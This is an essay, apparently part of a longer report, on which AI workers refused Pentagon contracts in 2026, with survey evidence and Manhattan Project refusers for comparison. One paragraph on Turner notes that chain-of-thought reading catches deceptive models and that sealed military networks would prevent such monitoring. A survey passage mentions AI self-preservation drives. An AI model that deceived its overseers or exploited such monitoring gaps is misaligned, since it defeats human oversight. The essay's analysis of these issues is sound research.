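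Reports give different totals because the count rose quickly. By the early evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Soon afterwards, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The count in mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) is 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. The site is small and not a strong source, but its total of 666 fits between the earlier counts and the nearly 900 that Nolan reported on 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at almost a thousand.

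On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed by name. Google signed the Pentagon contract within hours.

| Protest | Date of count | Signatures | Workforce | Signed | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | 2018 | about 4,000 | about 85,000 | 5% | not reported |
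| DeepMind letter | 2024 | about 200 | about 4,000 | 5% | not reported |
| We Will Not Be Divided, Google | 28 February 2026 | 573 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% | about half, both companies together |
| We Will Not Be Divided, OpenAI | 28 February 2026 | 93 | under 10,000 | at least 0.9% | about half, both companies together |
| Letter to Pichai | April 2026 | over 600 | nearly 195,000 | 0.3% | not reported |

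The fall from 5% to 0.3% at Google is partly due to who could sign and how long the lists stayed open. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, gave Fortune (2026) another explanation. She thought layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence and made organising harder, while companies hoped AI would replace some of their engineers. If she is right, a smaller protest doesn't necessarily mean fewer people disapproved.

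Only the letter to Pichai has a breakdown of signatories by team. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, DeepMind staff did most of the organising, and about two-fifths of the signatories worked there. Another two-fifths worked in Cloud. If DeepMind still had about 4,000 people, its 240 or so signatories were 6% of its staff, roughly thirty times the rate of about 0.2% in the rest of the company. If DeepMind had doubled in size since 2024, its rate would still be about sixteen times as high.

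This shows that people who built the AI, many of whom had joined a laboratory that promised not to arm anyone, objected at a far higher rate than Google's staff in general. It is not evidence about safety staff within DeepMind. DeepMind still supplied fewer than half of the signatures, and most of the others came from the division that would sell the service to the Pentagon.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 joint statement on slowing AI down, drew 330 signatures at OpenAI on its first day, three and a half times the 93 that the military letter had drawn there by 28 February. At Google the pattern was reversed, with 191 signatures on the July statement and 573 on the military letter. More OpenAI staff signed the military letter after February, so the gap there was smaller than these figures show, but a protest about danger clearly draws a different crowd from a protest about weapons and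 surveillance. Signing in February was probably riskier, since those signatories were asking their employers to defy the government. About half of them stayed anonymous, compared with about a quarter in July.

Some DeepMind staff tried to gain a permanent say through union recognition. In spring 2026, two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's employees in Britain, which would cover about 1,000 people tied to the London office, according to Fortune (2026). Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that there had been no vote. A union lets members refuse together without giving up their jobs or identifying a ringleader.

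### The people who resigned

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She expressed deep respect for Altman and planned to keep building what she called responsible physical AI. She objected to how the decision had been made, but accepted that the military could be a legitimate customer.

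Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, left on 9 June because he couldn't accept a Pentagon contract that, as he read it, placed no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he adds that he was unemployed. Turner knew of one other person who had left over the contract by then, René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android, whose job had nothing to do with AI safety.

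Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said the day after the contract was signed that he felt "incredibly ashamed". He resigned five months later, in October, and by then his reasons were partly about danger. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that he told the BBC Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings. He had also argued that current models weren't robust enough for such use. People who think war is a legitimate use of AI also fear unreliable models, and this part of his case would weaken if the models improved.

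Sofia Liguori's objection went further. A research engineer in London, she had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI to route power more efficiently through the electricity grid. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to doubt her place at the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October because she did not want to help build technology that made it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". Biddle contrasts her with the researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. In her resignation letter, though, she also called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

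Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports "several" recent resignations over the deals, and EconoTimes cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave, so the named cases are an undercount. Google told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract through a consistent process and has channels for staff to raise concerns without retaliation.

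Jeff Dean's departure is the hardest to classify. He was Google's chief scientist, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes him as a key figure in its AI work who had been there for 27 years. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He left in August 2026, three months after the Pentagon announced the contract. According to a copy of a news story on the site fast-feed, his next step is Discovery Loop, a startup for automating science and engineering experiments, which he founded with three other leading Google researchers. Colleagues speculated that the contract was a factor in his departure, but Dean has not publicly linked the two, so his departure alone isn't enough to count him as an objector.

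In September, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, two researchers on DeepMind's AGI safety staff, announced that they had left the company. Their public explanations, reported in Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, were about the speed of AI development and the risk of misaligned systems. Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Of the three DeepMind safety researchers known to have explained their departures in 2026, only Turner cited the military contract.

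### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's account is the most detailed record of a safety researcher trying to persuade other safety-minded people to object. However, the people he criticises have not given their own accounts, and he had to guess at private conversations between executives. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas.

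Turner's campaign began as an objection to Google's government business, not out of a fear about AI. In January 2026 officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and wanted it to stop. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use, he shifted to trying to prevent a military contract without limits. He judged that Google could easily ignore the resignations of a hundred ordinary research engineers, but not those of a few people it could hardly replace, so he concentrated on Dean.

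| Whom Turner approached | What he asked for | What happened, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade | A statement from him and from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he helped to found | Russell agreed on stage at a conference and promised a poll of members, but neither the statement nor the poll appeared |
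| Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of catastrophic risk | A statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse | His office declined without giving a reason |
| Colleagues at DeepMind and in Google's research division | A petition asking Dean to oppose the contract | About 250 signed within a day or two |
| Several senior Google employees | A promise to back Dean if he took a stand | They signalled that they would |
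| Jeff Dean | A court brief for Anthropic, then pressure on Pichai | Dean signed the brief but, Turner believes, never threatened to leave |
| Demis Hassabis | A reading of Turner's contract proposal | Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it |

More than 30 OpenAI and DeepMind employees filed the brief on 9 March, in a personal capacity, to support Anthropic's case against the government. Turner, a safety researcher, says that 18 of them came from DeepMind and that he recruited eight of those himself. Who signs depends on who is asked as well as who cares, so if other protests spread the same way, a single organiser on a safety team could make safety staff look much more rebellious than they are.

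His 25-page contract proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a review body to advise on contracts. The Cloud division would have held two of the seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but each such decision would have appeared in a yearly report to all AI employees.

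Turner brought the proposal to Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who referred him to the policy staff. Junior policy staff seemed keen but told him an answer would take months. He pressed the senior staff to put the proposal before Hassabis or openly decide not to, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They stopped replying. At the end of April he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

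Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm", and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. His experience partly supports this conclusion. Several of the people he approached were known for their concern about AI safety and had pledged to oppose autonomous weapons, but most of them would not confront the government when he asked. This is evidence that worry about AI does not reliably lead to refusal.

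But Turner wanted Russell and Bengio to criticise a particular government in public at a few days' notice, which is different from refusing to do wrong. Neither worked for Google or had any part in the contract that he could refuse, and Russell had warned Turner that he might not find the time. Dean took a risk by signing the brief when no other Google executive had. Turner infers that Dean can't have threatened to resign, because the contract would otherwise contain some binding limits. That inference is weak, since Pichai could have heard the threat and signed anyway. Turner also mentions one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal, and such private efforts leave few traces.

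His own objection combined the two kinds. He opposed the contract mainly because of what a government might do with AI that worked, but he also argued that the arrangement was dangerous. One of the better ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Google's specialists could not do that on a sealed military network, and nobody on the military side would be trained to do it by default. A person without his training might have missed this second problem, and an illegitimate project that kept its safety staff away would probably miss it too.

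### Were safety staff over-represented?

The evidence is mixed. Former safety and policy staff supplied most of the 12 signatures on the 2025 brief, a far larger share than they make up of OpenAI's workforce. But nearly everybody at OpenAI supported Altman in 2023, and the vast majority of the thousands who protested against Project Maven worked outside safety and policy. No one has published detailed enough job titles for the 2024 and 2026 letters to show whether safety and policy staff were overrepresented. About half of the names are missing from *We Will Not Be Divided*, so even a careful search of the rest would leave a large gap.

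Of the five people named here who resigned over military contracts, only Turner was safety staff. The others worked on robotics, phone security, general AI research and the electricity grid. Three of the five, including Turner, came from DeepMind, so safety staff supplied a third of its named objectors. If safety staff are 5% of DeepMind, the formula for share of objectors implies that they resigned at 9.5 times the rate of everyone else. If they are 10%, the ratio is 4.5. Both percentages are only illustrative.

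Those high ratios rest on one man, Turner. If safety staff were 5% of the laboratory, three leavers picked at random would include at least one of them 14% of the time. If they were 10%, the figure would be 27%. Had Turner stayed a few months longer, the estimated rate for safety staff would have been zero. Their true rate could be several times that of their colleagues or no higher.

The cases show that objectors to illegitimate projects include many people besides those who work on AI safety or are known to fear that AI will escape control. An organiser who screened out only the safety team would still face objectors like Kalinowski, Mayrhofer or Liguori. Surveys of AI researchers give a better estimate of each group's objection rate than lists of signatures do, because they also reach people who said nothing in these disputes.

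## What do AI researchers say they would refuse to do?

At least two research teams have asked AI researchers and engineers what they would do if their employer took on work they opposed. Both teams asked about military work and surveillance, but not about a coup or any other plainly illegitimate project, and they did so years before Google and OpenAI signed their 2026 contracts.

### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

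*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers conducted in September and October 2019. The team emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences, and 17% answered at least part of the survey. Four-fifths of respondents worked in academia, and 33% were doctoral students, compared with 20% of those who did not respond.

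Each person considered two of three military uses of AI, picked at random. For each, they said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on it for that country's armed forces or intelligence agencies. The three uses were lethal autonomous weapons; surveillance technologies that would let intelligence agencies analyse more images, video, sound and text; and logistics algorithms for storing and transporting military supplies. The questions did not mention whether the work was lawful or who had authorised it.

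Of the researchers who considered autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed other researchers working on them. For surveillance, 20% strongly opposed such work and 21% somewhat opposed it. Only 6% strongly opposed work on logistics, and 44% supported it.

People who opposed a use were then asked to imagine that their own organisation had decided to research it, and could choose as many responses as they liked. The percentages below are of everyone who considered that use, so anyone who did not oppose it counts as taking no action.

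| Response | Autonomous weapons (306 people) | Surveillance (289) | Logistics (281) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly to the media or online | 25% | 14% | 3% |
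| Speak out anonymously | 25% | 13% | 4% |

About 95 respondents (31%) said they would resign or threaten to resign. The survey combined the two in one option, although a threat is a much smaller step, so it is unclear how many expected to leave. They were also predicting their behavior in a situation most of them had never faced, and people often do less than they say they would.

For each use, about three-quarters of those who opposed it said they would avoid the project. The share of opponents who said they would resign or threaten to varied much more, from 42% for autonomous weapons to 27% for surveillance and 18% for logistics. So the most common form of refusal was to keep the job and work on something else, which deprives a project of the objector's skill without alerting others. Even for autonomous weapons, 22% of respondents were neutral or in favour, so an organiser would still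 have had people to recruit.

### Did the safety-minded answer differently?

Zhang and colleagues compared attitudes to military work by where people had studied and whether they worked in universities or industry. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), people with a first degree from Europe averaged −1.46 on autonomous weapons, and those with one from China averaged −0.89. On surveillance, people who had studied in China leaned slightly in favour, at 0.21, while those who had studied in the US leaned against, at −0.34. Academics and industry researchers gave almost identical answers about weapons.

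The survey team did not publish how refusal to do military work varied with concern about AI safety, although it asked respondents how familiar they were with safety research and how much priority that research should get. The team used these ratings to predict support for "pre-publication review", serious discussion of a study's possible harms before its release. Respondents who were more familiar with safety research, or who wanted it to have more priority, tended to support review more strongly. If enough people answered both sets of questions, the team could have run the same analysis on refusing military work. Outsiders can't, because the team promised respondents privacy and has not released individual answers.

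Even that analysis would only partly test the claim about safety-minded people. The survey described safety research as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". About 68% of respondents wanted it prioritized more. Someone planning to seize power with AI would also want a system that does what its operator intends. Wanting more of this research doesn't show that a person fears catastrophe or would care who the operator was.

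The answers about trust are more relevant to illegitimacy. Respondents rated how much they trusted organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Those who did their research in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in a 2018 survey. Respondents overall gave OpenAI 1.50 and DeepMind 1.37. So researchers in 2019 would probably have been more suspicious of a project run by an army than of one run by an AI company, though a chief executive could also use AI to take power.

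### Working for the Pentagon

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people in industry about Pentagon AI projects a few months later and found much less resistance (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*). The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Only 160 (4%) replied, and the researchers called the results a first step.

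Of the 140 people who gave a general view on working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. In an experiment within the survey, each person read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it.

Willingness was 86% for a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States and 81% for a similar one run with allies. It fell to 42% for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The headset group had only 19 people, eight of whom were willing, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Still, willingness was clearly lower for battlefield projects than for humanitarian ones.

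In the battlefield groups, the most common response was to avoid the project. Across all five groups, the least common were joining a public protest, resigning or threatening to, and speaking out publicly. That seems far from the 31% in the 2019 survey who would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons, but that question was about weapons that pick their own targets, and this one was about a headset. Most people in the 2019 survey were also academics, who probably thought their employer was unlikely to move into weapons.

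When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason not to do such work, 59% wrote about causing harm. Some meant deaths or mass surveillance. Others worried that officials did not understand the limits of AI, which is closer to an objection to danger. Slightly more than 40% said stronger Pentagon commitments on safety and security would make them more willing, and a similar share said the same about commitments on privacy and bias. A threat from foreign adversaries would have made 40% of those who already felt positive more willing, but only 9% of those who felt negative.

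People who trusted the US government more were also more positive about the work. This is weak evidence that refusal depends on what someone thinks of the authority in charge, regardless of their views on AI. The paper doesn't break down these results by concern about AI risk.

Only 31% of respondents usually knew who was funding the projects they worked on. This matters for covert projects, because people can't refuse a project over its backer if they don't know who the backer is. More than three-quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, far more than trusted the US military, and people who trust their employer may not think to ask who is funding a project.

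The research organisation RAND ran a larger survey, of 1,178 software engineers, between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of the respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to Executive Gov (2022), a trade news site. CSET compared the two surveys and concluded that most technology workers in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, and that their views varied with how the military would use the technology.

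### What the safety-minded believe and value

Two more recent surveys describe safety-minded people in more detail, but neither reports a question about what they would refuse to do. In spring 2024 AE Studio, which has its own AI alignment research programme, surveyed alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes answers from about 125 of them. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

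The survey measured the researchers' moral values on three scales. They scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority and loyalty to a group, and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control, varied widely and leaned slightly towards valuing it. About 55% called themselves politically progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative.

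AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares alignment researchers with the general population on personality, and with members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, on both personality and values. It doesn't compare them with other AI researchers, who may have much the same values. So although alignment researchers care little for authority and many of them care about freedom, the surveys don't show that they are likelier than other AI researchers to refuse to help a would-be dictator. Given the group's political lean, some might also refuse mainly because they dislike the politics of whoever is in power, and they might be slower to refuse a plotter from their own side.

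More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. When AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict each person's answer to that question from their personality and values, the liberty score was the most useful input. That ranking doesn't show whether people who value liberty were more or less likely to want a pause, but other researchers could settle this using the anonymised answers AE Studio has published. The same researchers generally rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research if it might also make AI more capable. So they did not favour a strict rule of abstaining even over danger, their usual ground for objecting.

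For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. Respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and thought others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

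People in both clusters have a reason to refuse an illegitimate project. Someone who expects AI to escape control would think the plotters likely to lose control of their system and cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is a controllable tool has less reason to fear that, but should find the coup itself more alarming, because it could leave the plotters firmly in charge. None of the nine statements Field asked people to rate was about who controls AI, so his results can't show which reason is stronger.

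His survey also shows how hard it is to say who counts as safety-minded. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 9% of respondents, at most about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

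Whether safety-minded people appear to be a majority of objectors could depend on how "safety-minded" is defined. If it means the 9% who work on safety, they would have to object at about ten times the rate of everyone else to make up more than half of objectors. If it means the 68% who in 2019 wanted safety research to have more priority, they would make up more than half even if they objected at half the rate of everyone else.

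### What has changed since the surveys

In 2019, 59% of the researchers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed supported Google's decision to let its Project Maven contract lapse, and 9% opposed it. Google and OpenAI now both have agreements with the Pentagon. The industry had taken military money before, as 47% of the companies where the CSET respondents worked had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. But companies now usually supply a general-purpose model, which the same staff build for every customer.

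This makes the most popular answer from 2019 harder to act on. A researcher could avoid Project Maven by working on another team, but someone who trains the general model that the Pentagon uses can avoid the military contract only by leaving the company or moving to work that doesn't improve the model. Some researchers who would have stayed and avoided the work in 2019 may now have to choose between accepting it and resigning.

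The workforce has also changed. The 2019 respondents wrote their papers before ChatGPT existed, and most worked in universities, while the people best placed to build or refuse an illegitimate project now work at a few companies. Anyone who joined those companies after the contracts accepted an employer that had them, which earlier staff might not have done, and some of the strongest objectors have left. The percentages from 2019 and 2020 are therefore a poor guide to what AI company staff would say today.

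### The comparison that would test the claim

Testing whether safety-minded researchers are the likeliest to refuse requires comparing how worried people are about an AI catastrophe with whether they would refuse an illegitimate project. Each of the four surveys provides part of the data for that comparison.

| Survey | Respondents | Concern about AI risk | Refusal of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 conference authors | Priority for safety research, broadly defined | Three military uses |
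| Aiken and colleagues | 160 US AI professionals | None reported | Five Pentagon contracts |
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers | Yes, including support for a pause | None reported |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Yes, in detail | None reported |

None of them published the full comparison, and only the 2019 team collected answers on both subjects.

A better survey could copy the CSET experiment and give each person one of four project descriptions at random. The project would be either lawful or illegitimate, and either cautious or reckless. The cautious illegitimate project is the most important, because anyone who refuses it can't be objecting to danger. If safety-minded people refused the reckless lawful project far more often than their colleagues did, but refused the cautious illegitimate one at the same rate, they would be more likely to refuse a project because it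 is dangerous, but not because it is illegitimate. Respondents would need to state their views on AI risk before reading about the project, and say separately whether they would decline, resign or report it.

Such a survey would have to be large. If a tenth of respondents were safety-minded, and 60% of them would refuse the illegitimate project compared with 45% of everyone else, researchers would need about 930 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap for that one description. That is nearly twice the 2019 sample. Recruiting equal numbers of safety-minded and other staff would cut the total to about 340. That design would measure how often each group objects, but not what share of all objectors each group makes up.

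## Who refused to work on earlier weapons projects?

Surveys record what people expect to do, but the history of weapons research shows what some scientists did once they knew roughly what they were building and had something to lose by leaving. The best-known case comes from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and by the usual account one scientist left for reasons of conscience.

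Many of the scientists in these cases objected to what the weapon was for, rather than to danger or, strictly speaking, to illegitimacy. They did not want to help kill civilians, however reliable the bomb was and however lawful the government that ordered it. This overlaps with objecting to illegitimacy, since a person may think that nobody has the right to use such a weapon, but a person can also hold this objection without objecting to the people in charge.

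### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. He had already calculated that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, but had tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. He doubted German scientists would have the same scruples, and when Germany overran Poland that September, he decided Britain needed a bomb so it could threaten to retaliate. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled wanting the bomb built so that nobody would use it.

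Rotblat moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico early in 1944. The size of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could manage anything similar in the middle of a war, but he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he kept working. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, remarked at dinner in the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally and was losing thousands of soldiers a day against Germany. The remark shocked Rotblat. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected a nuclear arms race between East and West.

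Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave straight away. He dated the conversation to October in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* gives November.

Chadwick took the request to the head of security at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. Rotblat could disprove dates and conversations the agents had recorded. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why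 he was leaving. Their cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the same British team, really was passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, and nobody at Los Alamos caught him. Security officers had instead built a case against a man who openly asked to leave. Anyone who screens staff for loyalty by looking for open objection could make the same mistake.

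Rotblat first publicly explained why he had left in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt that a museum has put online, also gives his explanation of why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before discussing how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat was gone, but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people scientists with a social conscience, and thought they were a minority. He wrote that the majority were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

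Some details of Rotblat's story are shaky. In his essay, Groves calls subduing the Russians the "real purpose" of the project. In an interview the Department of Energy quotes, it is the "whole purpose", and in the 1989 interview it is only one purpose among others. The gist is credible, because Groves testified in 1954 that almost from the start he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Rotblat also wrote that a box containing all his documents vanished from a train on his way home, yet his archive holds many papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) examines how such contradictions could have arisen. The contradictions don't cast doubt on his having left well before the bomb was finished.

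### Was he the only one?

According to the Department of Energy, Rotblat was the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons. That claim doesn't cover people who declined to join or who worked at the project's other sites, and it may also miss people who hid their reasons for leaving. Rotblat himself left with a cover story, and a colleague who did the same but never wrote an essay about it would appear to have left because of family troubles.

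Some evidence from inside the project still suggests that very few people refused. Robert Wilson, who headed the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, said decades later that he knew of nobody who had left, or even suggested leaving, when Germany was defeated. He couldn't understand why he hadn't left himself, except that people weren't considering the idea at the time. Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, did quit in 1943 after about six weeks, but his complaint was mainly about Groves's strict security rules.

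Rotblat also learned earlier than most of his colleagues that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. American intelligence found this in 1944, according to Houghton, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject, and Chadwick told Rotblat. Most people on the project learned how little the Germans had achieved only after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. For some months, then, they lacked the information that had persuaded Rotblat to leave. But by May 1945, everyone knew that Germany had surrendered. The first test was still ten weeks away, and nobody is known to have left Los Alamos because of the surrender.

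Leaving was also easier for him than for most, because he answered to Chadwick rather than to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and had never planned to settle in America. He felt a special responsibility too, because he had started the work in Liverpool on his own initiative, while others had been recruited.

His main reason for leaving was that the bomb no longer had the purpose he had accepted. An accident at Los Alamos exposed him to 150 rads of radiation and left him severely ill for days, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, but he did not give this as a reason. Concern about the arms race that Bohr described is closer to a fear of catastrophe, but by 1944 many of the project's scientists feared a post-war arms race, as CERN Courier describes. If many people had this fear and only one of them left, fear of catastrophe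 was a poor predictor of who would leave.

Refusing to join was more common than leaving, a distinction Marnham draws in *Shadow of the Bomb*, his review of a Rotblat biography. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, had fled Germany for Sweden when the British team invited her to Los Alamos. She replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project Lise Meitner* dates the invitation to 1942, and Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates it to 1943. She had worked as an X-ray technician with the German and Austrian side in the First World War and had seen what weapons did to people. She objected to the project's purpose, even though she knew the enemy was the Germany she had fled.

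*In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) gives other examples. Max Born, a German physicist in exile in Edinburgh, wanted Hitler destroyed by force but detested doing so by killing ordinary people in their homes. He stayed out of the bomb work and unsuccessfully advised Fuchs, who worked with him, to do the same. Franco Rasetti, a longtime colleague of Enrico Fermi in Rome, went to a Canadian university while Fermi went to the Manhattan Project, and told his old friends that he objected to using nuclear research for war. Leon Katz, a Canadian, improved the accuracy of naval guns but turned down an offer to work on the bomb. Watkins admires these people and treats their refusal as proof of foresight, but that is hard to establish because most scientists who joined reasonably feared a German bomb. None of them seems to have refused because the project was unlawful or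 because they thought it would get out of control.

### Protest from Chicago

Far more people objected but stayed. Most of those on record worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had finished much of its part in the project by 1945.

James Franck, a German Nobel laureate there, had joined on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials if the bomb neared completion. In June 1945 he chaired the committee of seven that wrote the Franck Report. The committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan, predicting that America would lose the trust of other countries and set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. A panel of four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

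The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was on the committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people signed it (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He told the physicist Edward Teller that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" (*Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, 1945). He rewrote it to win more support, and 70 people, including him, signed the version dated 17 July (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, 1945). The signers accepted that Truman might have to use the bomb if Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused them.

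The signatories asked Truman to use his power as commander-in-chief with restraint, but did not dispute his authority. They objected to the bomb's purpose and also warned that if rival powers had these weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in constant danger of sudden annihilation.

In July, 150 scientists at the laboratory also voted on five options for the bomb. Only 23 (15%) wanted to use it in the most militarily effective way. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, which might still have killed people. Sixteen wanted a public demonstration and no military use, and three wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. These 19 voters (13%) opposed any military use, and none of them is known to have resigned over it.

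Szilard also sent the first version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, and at Los Alamos. His cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) pointed out that people were condemning Germans for their silence about Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse. Gest, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that staff there had been meeting to discuss the political implications of atomic energy well before the first test. Teller did not circulate the petition at Los Alamos, and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. The lack of Los Alamos signatures is therefore weak evidence about opinion there.

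The petition never reached Truman. The army's files contain two later lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. After the bombs fell on Japan, many scientists formed groups that eventually became the Federation of American Scientists, according to *The early days of Pugwash* in Physics Today.

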